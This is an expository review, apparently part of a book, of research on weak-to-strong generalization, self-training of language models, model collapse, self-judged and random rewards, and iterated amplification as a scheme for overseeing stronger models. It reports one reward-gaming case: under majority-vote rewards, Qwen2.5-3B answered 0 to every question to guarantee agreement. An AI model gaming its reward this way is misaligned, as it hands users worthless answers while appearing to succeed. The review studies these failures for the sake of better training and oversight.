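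The second condition is the hardest to check. Suppose a teacher values houses by floor area and street noise, adding one unit on quiet streets and subtracting one on noisy streets. The student can use only floor area, so it learns the teacher's valuation without the noise adjustment, and the misfit between them is 1. If noise doesn't affect prices, the teacher's error is 1 and the student's is 0. If noise affects prices exactly as the teacher thinks, the teacher's error is 0 and the student's is 1. The misfit is the same in both cases, so we can't use it alone to determine whether the student is better or worse than the teacher.

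Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal in simulations. When they swapped the roles of teacher and student, the misfit matched how much accuracy the student lost. The reversal also happened without a swap, because a larger student can be the weaker network when both have very little data for learning general features. In that case, an eight-layer student learned poorer features than its two-layer teacher and lost accuracy when it trained on the teacher's labels.

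They also proved a version with weaker assumptions, in which the truth only has to be close to something the student can learn and the student sees a limited number of labels. This version adds error terms to the inequality, which can matter in practice. In one test on real data, eight small models each taught a larger one to predict a property of molecules. Each student's error was between 0.04 and 0.17 higher than its teacher's error minus the misfit, so the students gained less than the simple inequality guarantees. But the teacher's error minus the misfit was still a useful guide, because the student for which it was smallest also had the smallest true error.

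### Wrong labels with rightly labelled neighbours

A weak AI model is unlike the careless teacher, because it usually gives the same answer when asked about the same photograph twice. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore treat the teacher's response to each item as fixed, whether it is the right label, the wrong label or no label.

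Their example is a crude rule for sorting film reviews. The rule labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative, and it skips reviews with neither word. They want to know when a student can correct the rule's wrong labels, and when it can also learn to sort the reviews that the rule skipped.

Whether a student corrects a wrong label depends on how the rule labels neighbouring examples, which for reviews could be paraphrases. Suppose the rule mislabels one review but correctly labels twenty paraphrases of it. A student that gives a review and its paraphrases the same label has to disagree with either the one wrong label or the twenty correct ones. The student that fits the labels best will disagree with the wrong one, and so correct it.

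Lang and colleagues make this precise with a condition called expansion. Take any large enough group of correctly labelled reviews that some student could get right. If the group contains a share $p$ of all the correctly labelled reviews, then more than a share $cp$ of the mislabelled reviews must have a neighbour in the group. The number $c$ measures how well the mislabelled reviews are connected to the correctly labelled ones. Let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error rate on reviews with the same true label, which must be below one half, and let $m$ be how often the student disagrees with the teacher on them. If the student always treats neighbours alike, and doesn't disagree with the teacher too often, its error rate is at most

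$$m+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

For example, if the teacher is wrong on 20% of the reviews, the student disagrees with 20% of the labels and $c$ is 0.9, the student is wrong on at most 13%. But if $c$ is 0, the bound is 40%, which doesn't show that the student improves on the teacher. For the misinformed mushroom teacher, $c$ is 0 if photographs are neighbours only when they show the same kind of mushroom, because none of its mistakes has a correctly labelled neighbour.

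For unlabelled reviews, Lang and colleagues require suitable connections both to correctly labelled reviews and to mislabelled ones. The simplest case shows why this is useful. Suppose the student is wrong on a share $e$ of the unlabelled reviews, and the connections are so even that it is also wrong on a share $e$ of each labelled group. It disagrees with the teacher when exactly one of them is wrong, so

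$$m=e(1-\alpha)+(1-e)\alpha=\alpha+e(1-2\alpha).$$

If the teacher is wrong on 20% of the labelled reviews and the student disagrees with 26% of the labels, then $e$ is 10%. We can therefore use the student's answers on labelled reviews to calculate how often it is wrong on unlabelled ones.

In a test on real film reviews, the student was a simple classifier built on a language model's representation of each text. On negative reviews that the rule had labelled, the error rate fell from 11% for the rule to 4% for the student. On positive ones, it rose from 33% to 35%. The measured expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, and the theory guaranteed an improvement only for the negative ones. On reviews the rule had skipped, the student's error rate was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, much better than guessing. All these are the worst results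 from five training runs.

A student that only counts words could have fitted the rule perfectly by looking for the same two words, and would have learned nothing more. The language model learned more because it could detect which texts were similar, just as the mushroom student needed to know which photographs showed the same kind of mushroom.

### How newer theories explain the gain

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the misfit inequality to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error and the measure behind cross-entropy, which developers commonly use to train classifiers. The proof still needs the student's set of functions to be convex, which it often isn't in practice. Mulgund and Pabbaraju get around this by letting the student blend $k$ functions, which adds an error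 term that vanishes as $k$ grows.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, dropped convexity altogether, along with the assumption that the student can learn the true function. For squared error, their argument starts from an identity that holds for any student, teacher and truth:

$$d(s,f)=d(w,f)-d(s,w)+2\,\mathbb{E}[(s-f)(s-w)].$$

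The student gains if the last term is small enough. Xu and colleagues treat the teacher as one of many that the same training process could have produced from different data. For any given student, they average the answers of all the teachers that might have produced it. If the student's answers match that average, the last term is zero on average over all possible outcomes of training.

The gain here comes from averaging away the peculiarities of a single teacher. If every possible teacher makes the same mistake, the student makes it too. If the student is far from the average teacher, the last term can outweigh the misfit and make the student worse than its teacher. Xu and colleagues give an example in which making the student large enough brings it close to the average teacher. But their result holds only on average over many training runs, so it does not guarantee an improvement with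 any particular teacher.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) examines how a student can learn something its teacher can't. It uses artificial pictures made up of patches, which it compares to photographs of dogs, where a face is an easy clue and a small tail is a hard one. The teacher, a simple linear network, can use only the easy clues, so it does no better than guessing on pictures with only hard ones. But many pictures contain both, and the teacher can label those correctly by the face. A more flexible student can then learn from those labels that the tail also indicates a dog.

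In this theory, the gain comes from the pictures with both clues. If the student has too few examples, it fails because it memorises irrelevant background instead of learning the hard clue. With plenty of examples, it can get nearly everything right early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the teacher's labels. But when Oh and colleagues kept training the student until it fitted every label, its error rate rose almost to the teacher's.

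In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026), a student network outperforms its teacher entirely because training stops early. The teacher is a network that makes mistakes only because it is too small, and the student is a similar network of unlimited size. The student learns the broad pattern in the teacher's answers before it learns the teacher's mistakes. If training never stops, the student reproduces the teacher exactly.

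Oliveira and Paquette find that the student's error can't fall below the square of the teacher's, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. For example, a teacher with an error of 0.1 can't produce a student with an error below 0.01. For some simple targets, stopping training at the right time brings the student's error down to roughly this limit. If training stops too soon, the student hasn't learned the pattern and may be worse than the teacher. Some targets combine patterns that call for different stopping times, so no single stopping time achieves the full gain. These results come from formulas that approximate large networks, and for the most common type of network the authors assume, without proof, that the approximation holds.

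A student can gain even with no advantage over its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and a student that fit the same kind of linear formula by the same rule, and neither stops training early. The teacher trains on noisy true answers, and the student trains only on the teacher's answers to $m$ new questions. If the formula has more weights than the student has questions, many settings of the weights fit the answers perfectly, and the rule chooses the one with the smallest weights. The student therefore copies only the part of the teacher's formula that its questions reveal.

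This helps the student if the missing part was mostly noise and hurts it otherwise. With too few questions, the student learns too little, and with too many, it also copies the teacher's noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate that the student can gain over one range of $m$, two separate ranges, or every $m$ smaller than the number of weights, depending on the noise and on how the inputs vary. They note that a large study of language models also found that adding teacher labels eventually removed the student's advantage.

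### Sharpening

A model can also learn from its own answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that when this works, it is because the model can recognise good answers more easily than it can produce them, a difference often called the generation-verification gap. They use "sharpening" to mean training a model towards the answers it already rates most highly.

The simplest rating of an answer is the probability the model assigns to it. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, so it can calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer can be very hard. Suppose a model answers in two steps. It starts with A 60% of the time and then chooses equally among three continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 0.20. It starts with B 40% of the time and then chooses one particular continuation 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability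 of 0.36. Choosing the more probable step each time produces an answer that starts with A, although the most probable answer starts with B.

One way to sharpen the model is to collect several of its answers, keep the one to which it assigns the highest probability, and train it to give that answer directly. Ten samples include the B answer about 99% of the time. After enough training, the model gives the B answer in nearly every reply. The step-by-step method then finds it too, since Huang and colleagues prove that this method always finds an answer whose probability is above one half.

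The difficulty of sharpening depends on how often the model produces its best-rated answer. Huang and colleagues measure this by dividing one by that answer's probability and averaging over questions. The result is about 2.8 in the example, but it would be a million if the best-rated answer had a probability of one in a million. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only collects answers and checks their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this figure. A method that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes do better.

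Sharpening trains a model to give the answers it already rates highest. Like the factors of 8,051, these answers are fixed before anyone works them out, and someone with unlimited computing power could have found them from the model's ratings without any training. Sharpening makes the model more useful because it no longer has to search for them. Once the model gives its best-rated answer every time, sharpening it again by the same ratings changes nothing.

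The process can also remove correct answers that the original model sometimes gave. Suppose the correct answer in the example was one of the three that start with A. The original model gave it 20% of the time, but the sharpened model hardly ever does. The sharpened model is more consistent but less accurate, and collecting more of its answers is unlikely to turn up the right one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes that the most probable answers are good ones. They found some support for this in a test on mathematics problems, where one model's correct answers tended to be more probable than its wrong ones, but they needed to know the correct answers to run the test.

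### What a user can check without the truth

A user who has only the questions and the models' answers could test some, but not all, of the assumptions in each of these theories.

| Source of the gain | She can check without the truth | She can't check without the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit | Whether the student's functions form a convex set, and how far student and teacher disagree | Whether the student can learn the true function |
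| Neighbours | Whether the student treats neighbours alike | Which labels are wrong, and so whether they have correctly labelled neighbours |
| Averaging over teachers | How much the teachers she has trained differ | Which mistakes they all share |
| Early stopping | How closely the student fits the labels so far | When further training starts to do harm |
| A limited number of labels | How the inputs vary | How much of the teacher's formula is noise |
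| Sharpening | How often sampling finds highly rated answers | Whether those answers are right |

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) show that a less accurate teacher can produce a more accurate student. They study students that learn by fitting a linear formula, and divide each teacher's error into a part that the student can copy and a part that it can't. Suppose the student is able to learn the truth. One teacher has an error of 0.20, all of which the student can copy. Another has an error of 0.50, but the student can copy only 0.05 of it. The student ends up with an error of 0.20 if it learns from the first teacher and 0.05 if it learns from the second.

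But the user can't see either part of the error without knowing the truth. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the questions, the teachers' answers and the students' answers are exactly the same. Training on the first teacher's answers lowers the squared error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other. Any method that uses only those questions and answers to judge whether training helps will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations. Training more students or collecting more unlabelled questions doesn't change this.

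A few true answers can be enough to choose among several teachers. With four teachers, the user needs to know how the truth relates to the differences between the four resulting students, which comes to at most three unknown numbers even if the student uses thousands of features. Li and Cai prove that the number of true answers required depends on those few unknowns and not on the size of the student. The answers can be noisy, but their errors must average to zero on every kind of question. If the person who supplies them makes the same mistake as a teacher, the user can end up choosing the wrong teacher.

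## Experiments on language models that train on their own output

Li and Cai proved that someone without the true answers can't always tell whether training on a model's answers has helped. Researchers can find out by choosing questions whose answers they know, hiding those answers during training, and using them afterwards to mark the model.

The experiments differ most in what goes back into the model. Sometimes a model trains on text that an earlier version wrote, with no selection. Sometimes it trains on answers that it has rated itself. Other researchers use an outside test, such as running a program, checking a proof or playing a game to its end under fixed rules. People call all of this self-improvement. The peer-reviewed survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any automated, repeated process without continuing human supervision,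 even one that includes a separate teacher model or verifier. "Closed loop" is a narrower term for a process that receives no signal from outside the system.

### Text that goes straight back in

A simple exercise with random numbers shows what can go wrong. Draw 100 numbers from a normal curve, the symmetrical bell curve that describes many measurement errors. Fit a new normal curve to those numbers, draw 100 more from the new curve, and repeat. The best-fitting curve is centred on the sample's own average. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true centre, so the fitted variance (the average squared distance from the centre) comes out 1% too small on average. If $v_t$ is the variance after $t$ rounds, then

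$$\mathbb{E}[v_t]=\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^t v_0 ,$$

which after 100 rounds is about 37% of the original variance.

The centre also drifts, because each sample's average misses the centre of its curve by a small random amount. The expected squared drift grows by exactly as much as the expected variance shrinks. After 100 rounds, the centre is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it started. Unlike the trembles in Roxanne's overnight readings, these errors don't cancel, because each new curve starts from the last one's misplaced centre. Nobody could detect the drift from the latest sample, because it fits the latest curve well.

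Shrinking variance affects rare cases most. In the original curve, about one number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the centre. If the variance falls to 37% and the centre does not move, only about one in 1.4 million lies beyond that same distance.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported a similar narrowing in generative AI models in *Nature* in 2024. As *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts, they found that indiscriminate training on model-made content caused "irreversible defects" and that rare events vanished from the models' output, which researchers call model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three kinds of error that build up over the rounds. One comes from finite samples, and it is the only one that affects the refitted curve. The other two arise because a model may be unable to express the true pattern and because training is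 imperfect.

Many of the early studies assumed that each round's output replaced the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when the old data is kept. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained a fresh model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. Models trained only on the new stories predicted unseen stories less and less well, and by the tenth round one was writing sentences such as "It was other." The prediction error stayed level or fell when the old stories were kept.

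Keeping all the data also gives later models more to train on. As a control, Gerstgrasser and colleagues grew the training set at the same rate but used only the latest model's stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly. A calculation with simple linear models gives the same ordering. If new data replace old, every round adds as much error as the first. If the training set grows but is all synthetic, round $i$ adds about $1/i$ as much. If the original data and every later batch stay in, round $i$ adds at most about $1/i^2$ as much.

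| Training data in each round | Error after 100 rounds, as a multiple of the first round's |
|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 100 |
| Growing set, all from the latest model | about 5.2 |
| Original data plus every synthetic batch | at most about 1.6 |

The sum $1+1/4+1/9+\dots$ never exceeds 1.65, so in the last case the error stays bounded however long the process runs.

Keeping the data doesn't always work this well. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories, so the TinyStories experiment shows that retained data can stop models from drifting away from those data, whether or not the data are true.

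Fresh real data can improve a model as well as prevent its decline. In *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), researchers retrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in several ways. It collapsed when trained only on synthetic documents, but improved when each round added a fixed number of new real ones, even though the synthetic batches grew and made up an increasing share of the total.

Two theoretical results that appear to conflict address different questions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), an unreviewed work, argues that keeping even 1% real data qualitatively changes whether errors grow without limit over many rounds. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress, meaning that a larger training set no longer helps. Both results could hold, since a model could stop improving without collapsing.

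### How well a model judges its own answers

A model could discard the answers it judges to be wrong before training on the rest. This helps if it judges answers better than it produces them. In a paper for the 2025 ICLR conference, Yuda Song and colleagues measured this generation-verification gap as the improvement in a model's answers after they are filtered by its own judgments. They found that one version of the gap grows with the amount of computation used to train the model.

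The gap can be small. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint mostly by Google researchers, reports a test of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with four billion parameters. The test used puzzles set on an island like Barnett's, but without fools, where the solver must work out from the islanders' statements who is a knight and who is a knave. The model judged 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, and accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted solutions would have raised the share of right ones from 50% to 55%.

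After one round of training on its own verdicts, the model accepted 31 right solutions and 9 wrong ones, which would have raised the share of right solutions to 78%. So training on weak verdicts also improved the model's judging, at least on puzzles from the training set. Developers can also train this skill directly. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to check their own solutions also became good at checking another model's.

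The gap between judging an answer and producing one has different causes in different subjects. In the preprint *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish facts, which are easier to recognise than to recall, from calculations, which can take less work to check than to do. They treat taste separately, since people can admire prose they couldn't write. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to recognise these facts before they could produce them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones dropped sharply, while their ability to recognise them declined more gradually.

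This makes self-checking look promising, but Davidson and colleagues also found that it can miss outdated facts. When they changed the answers in the training text and trained the models further, the models switched to the new answers but accepted both old and new when asked to check them. Such a model would let the old answers through its own filter. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar weakness on real facts, such as share prices and basketball scores. A model's verdicts on facts about the world are also limited by the text it learned from, since more reasoning won't reveal a score that it never saw.

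### Repeated training on self-judged answers

Qi and colleagues tested how far a model could get by repeating the process. For each puzzle, Gemma 3 4B wrote eight solutions and judged each one sixteen times. In the basic setting, a solution counted as good if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable and as bad if at least 60% were unfavourable. The researchers discarded the rest, then trained the model to prefer good solutions to bad ones. They used puzzles with two or three islanders for training and puzzles with two to eight for testing.

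| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 78.0% |
| One self-judged round | 40.7% | 77.4% |
| Two self-judged rounds | 43.3% | 78.2% |
| Three self-judged rounds | 44.1% | 78.8% |
| One round with true labels | 46.6% | not given |
| One self-judged round, then one with true labels | 53.2% | not given |

The model became more accurate without anyone telling it which solutions were right, but the last column hardly changes. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-judged training mainly makes a model more confident in problem-solving methods it already had, as the theory of sharpening predicts. They don't give the same figure for training with true labels, so it isn't clear that labels would have done better on this measure.

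The final round with true labels gave a larger gain than the second or third self-judged round. The third round's gain also depended on which threshold Qi and colleagues used for accepting a solution. The best of the four they tried gave 44.1%, but the other three gave between 40.4% and 42.6%, all below the score after two rounds. Someone without the true answers wouldn't have known which threshold to choose or when to stop.

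Self-judged training can still reduce the need for true labels. In another test, the second round used harder puzzles, judged against true labels. The model reached 53.3% whether the first round had used true labels or its own judgments.

Results also depended heavily on the model. Gemma 3 12B, which could revise its solutions in response to its own criticism before training on them, rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with true labels. Gemma 3 1B gained nothing from the same method, though true labels raised it from 7.8% to 12.5%. These models are small by current standards, and a larger one might close the gap. But on ordinary mathematics problems, Gemma 3 4B rose only from 75.8% to 77.4% after training on questions without automatically checkable answers.

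### Revising an answer without new information

A model can also try to correct an answer without further training. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a preprint by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), describes a 2024 study in which Jie Huang and colleagues found that models couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and often got worse when they tried.

Qi and colleagues counted what happened to 100 of Gemma 3 4B's puzzle solutions after one round of criticism and revision. Revision fixed 27 of the 41 wrong solutions (66%) and spoiled 12 of the 59 right ones (20%), so the number of right solutions rose from 59 to 74. If the same rates applied to a model that was already right 90% of the time, revision would fix about 7 wrong answers in every 100 and spoil about 18 right ones. At these rates, revision would lower the total for any model that started above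 about 76%. A model that revises every answer can therefore end up with fewer right answers, even if it fixes wrong answers at a much higher rate than it spoils right ones.

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), an unreviewed study by a single author, followed repeated revision for longer. Three small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked through 144 sequences, revising each answer ten times. Without outside help, the models changed 55% less text per revision in the later revisions than in the early ones. Their accuracy on arithmetic and programming stayed level or fell slightly. In half of the sequences, DeVilling included one outside check, such as a calculation, at the third step, and the amount of change then rose by 28%.

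DeVilling interprets the decline as a structural limit on self-correction. The accuracy results support this interpretation for these models, but the amount of change is a poor measure of progress. A model that had found the right answer would also stop changing it, and an outside check could make a model rewrite more without improving its accuracy.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Many developers improve a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When developers don't know the correct answer, they can reward the answer the model gives most often. This treats agreement as a sign of truth, as one might with several witnesses, although all the answers come from the same model.

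Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues tried this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Training on the test questions without their answers improved the model's majority answers. But with longer training, accuracy on separate test questions collapsed just as the reward suddenly rose. The same happened when the model trained on a set of 12,000 mathematics problems for more than two passes.

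*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 training steps on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, gave the final answer 0 regardless of the question. On a problem about a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then answered 0. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether it is right or wrong. This explains why the method can work at first, since it helps on questions where the right answer is already the most common. The proof doesn't by itself explain why a model would answer 0 to everything. But the same parameters produce all the answers, and giving the same answer to every question is an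 easy way to guarantee agreement.

Agreement among a model's answers is also a poor warning signal. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compares training on majority votes with training on true answers, using Qwen2.5-7B and problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest. The share of attempts that agreed with the majority rose much faster under voting, so judging progress by agreement would have favored the worse method.

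*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes attempts to make voting safer. Some methods ignore uncertain majorities, and one watches for correct answers disappearing from the vote before a wrong majority takes over. These methods reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when votes can replace true answers, and asks whether the errors share a component across a batch of questions. This is the right question because scattered wrong votes could largely cancel in training, but a shared error wouldn't.

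### Improvement under random rewards

A model can improve even when the feedback it receives is bad. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues tested this by giving rewards at random. Their main result, as reported in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), was that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points on a standard set of 500 problems. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that rewards for wrong answers, or just for using the right format, also produced significant gains.

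A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model must have improved for some other reason. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations:

- Reinforcement learning usually includes clipping, a limit on how far each update can change the model. Clipping may favour habits that the model already has, and this model had a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.
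- The model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of them, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, managed 3.8%. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- The effect may depend on how strong the model is to begin with. Researchers who favour this view calculate that clipping is too weak to explain the gains, and they find gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

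*Spurious Rewards Paradox* supports the second explanation and attributes the gains to the model retrieving memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Shao and colleagues left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to such details. The omission may have lowered the starting score, so part of the gain could come from the model learning how to present answers it could already find.

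*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2, an open model, with random rewards on strings of random text instead of problems. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the random text came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Since neither the text nor the rewards could teach any mathematics, the instruction seems to have brought out an ability the model already had.

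This control affects how to read every other experiment on self-training. By Bayes' rule, a result supports the claim that the feedback was good only if that result was less likely with worthless feedback than with good feedback. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a gain of 20 points on those problems is about as likely with a coin toss as with a good judge, so the gain is almost no evidence that the judge is good, even though the model did become more accurate on the test.

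Researchers can control for this by adding a run with random rewards and counting only the difference, which here is 7.7 points. They can also test several model families and use problems written after the models were trained. In Shao's study, Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on problems from the 2025 AIME contest. Qi and colleagues tested both Gemma and Qwen models on logic puzzles that reduce the risk of memorised answers. But they compared the model's own verdicts with true labels, not random ones, so their study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the quality of the verdicts.

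### Tests that the model doesn't mark itself

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, compares a closed loop with two open ones. The experiment used a small search program, not a language model. The program had to find which of 11,250 rules had produced a string of zeros and ones, starting from the first eight digits. It did this for 48 rules, with 14 cycles for each.

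In the closed loop, the program chose a rule that fitted its evidence, used it to predict another digit, and added the prediction to that evidence. In the open loops, it received a true digit each cycle, either at a random position or at the position where the leading rules left the most doubt about the digit.

| Source of the added digit | Later digits predicted correctly | Exact rule found | Agreement with accepted evidence |
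|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% | 100% |
| Truth, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Truth, at the most doubtful position | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would have predicted about half of the digits correctly. The last column is the most useful part of the experiment. All three loops agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, and only the outside marking showed that one of them had learned nothing and, like Roxanne, had only recorded a source agreeing with itself.

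The rest of the result is less surprising, because eight binary digits can separate the 11,250 rules into at most 256 groups. The closed loop therefore never had enough information to pick out most of the rules, while the open loops received 14 more true digits. The experiment shows the value of new data, but not what an outside judge adds when a model already has enough information to find the answer.

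Absolute Zero, a system that Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes closer to testing that. As Qi and colleagues describe it, a language model invents programming tasks and then tries to solve them. For example, it might write a short program and predict its output. A code executor runs the program to check that the task makes sense and that the answer is right. People supply no problems or solutions, but the model can't make a wrong prediction correct by agreeing with itself. However, because the model chooses the tasks, it could leave some of its weaknesses untested.

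Qi and colleagues retested a released version of Absolute Zero built on Qwen2.5-7B. It solved 32.8% of a set of hard mathematics problems and 5.1% of the knights-and-knaves puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had tuned from the same model to follow instructions, solved 49.7% and 18.1%. Qi and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, because Absolute Zero started from a model without that tuning. The scores show that training on self-made tasks didn't match ordinary tuning on these two tests, but they don't show how much it helped.

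Even perfect checking may not take a model far beyond what it could already do. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a preprint, describes a model that wrote small programs to transform text strings. An exact interpreter checked every program, and no stronger model took part. Self-training helped, and the level the model could reach rose over the rounds. But when the researchers allowed many attempts per problem, the original model overtook the trained one in every run. The interpreter could identify correct programs with certainty, but only among those the model wrote, and training made the model less likely to try unusual ones.

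## Tests of iterated amplification and weak-to-strong oversight

The interpreter in the string-transforming experiment could mark every program by running it. A planner could wait ten years to see how a city's transport plan turned out, but a developer would collect very few such outcomes to train a model on. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method called iterated amplification for training models on questions that people can neither answer well themselves nor mark reliably.

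### Breaking up a question

Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A person who can't compare the designs directly can ask smaller questions, such as which would be more useful, which would cost more, and what could go wrong with each. If cost is still too hard to judge, she can split it into building costs, maintenance costs and disruption to the city. She can estimate the building costs by asking what comparable projects cost and how this one differs. With these answers, she can choose better than she could have unaided. She also has to make value judgments, such as which risks the city should accept.

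In iterated amplification, copies of the model under training answer the smaller questions. Write $H$ for the human overseer and $X$ for the model:

1. Take a question from a large and varied collection.
2. $H$ asks a smaller question that would help, and a copy of $X$ answers it. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
3. $H$ uses the answers to answer the original question.
4. Train $X$ to give that answer straight away, without any smaller questions.
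5. Go back to step 1 with the improved $X$.

Christiano and colleagues write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the team that produces the answer in step 3. Each round therefore trains a new model to imitate the old model's team:

$$X_{t+1}\approx\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_t).$$

To save $H$'s time, they also train a second model that replaces $H$ in most of the training by imitating how $H$ asks questions and combines answers. They have to keep updating this model because $H$'s choices depend on $X$'s answers, which change as $X$ improves.

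At first $X$ answers at random, so it can learn only what $H$ works out alone. Once $X$ has learned those answers, $H can rely on $X$ for them and tackle slightly harder questions. If $H$ always asks $X$ three smaller questions, the first model imitates one person, the second a team of four, and the third a team of thirteen. After ten rounds, the model would imitate a team of 29,524 people if every imitation were perfect.

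### The argument by induction

The case for trusting the final model has the form of a proof by mathematical induction. Call a person, team or model trustworthy if its answers serve $H$'s purposes as well as its abilities allow. The argument needs three premises:

- $H$ is trustworthy.
- If a model is trustworthy, so is the team that $H$ forms with copies of it.
- If a team is trustworthy, so is a model trained to imitate it.

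It follows that the model is trustworthy after any number of rounds. One attraction of the scheme is that the overseer's abilities grow with the model's, so she never has to supervise a model far beyond her own level.

The circularity lies in the training answers. Part of the reason to believe the model's verdict on the transit designs is that a team agreed with it, and the team relied on copies of an earlier version of the same model. But if we trace the support back through those versions, we reach a human who answered simple questions without help. In this way the scheme resembles Lorenzen's raft, where each step uses only what earlier steps have supplied. $H$ also takes part in every round, so the scheme relies on her judgment repeatedly.

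However, nothing in the loop tests the two conditional premises. If imitation introduces a fault, copies of the faulty model join the next team, and the next model learns to agree with them. Close agreement between a model and its overseer shows that the training worked, but both could be wrong. Christiano and colleagues point out that the main difference between their method and AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by a similar process, is that iterated amplification has no external objective, whereas the rules of Go determine who has won.

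### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five artificial tasks, using a short hand-written program in place of the human overseer. One task involves repeating a fixed rearrangement of up to 64 items, like shuffling cards the same way each time. To find where the card in position 5 ends up after 13 shuffles, the program asks the model where it is after six, then where a card starting from there would be after six more, and finally looks up the effect of one more shuffle. The lookup is always correct, so the process includes some correct information that doesn't come from the model.

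The other tasks were to evaluate a variable through a chain of definitions, add up a function's values over the inputs that match a pattern, measure distances in a network of one-way links, and find which label belongs to a tree containing a given point. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model on the true answers. The models trained by amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, though they took about twice as much computation per question. Training on true answers required tens of millions of them, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-written overseer, depending on the task.

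The network task is the most directly circular. To find the first step on a route, the overseer asks the model for it. It gets a second suggestion by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of the starting point. It then looks up whether each suggestion is a neighbour. If only one is, it keeps that one, and if both are, it asks the model about distances and keeps the closer one. The model's own answers are thus used to correct it. This can work because the lookups can show that the model is wrong, and the random neighbours include steps that it wouldn't have suggested.

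Accuracy fell slightly at every level. The model was always slightly less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was slightly less accurate on harder questions than the model was on questions one level below, because the team needed correct answers to several easier questions to get one harder question right.

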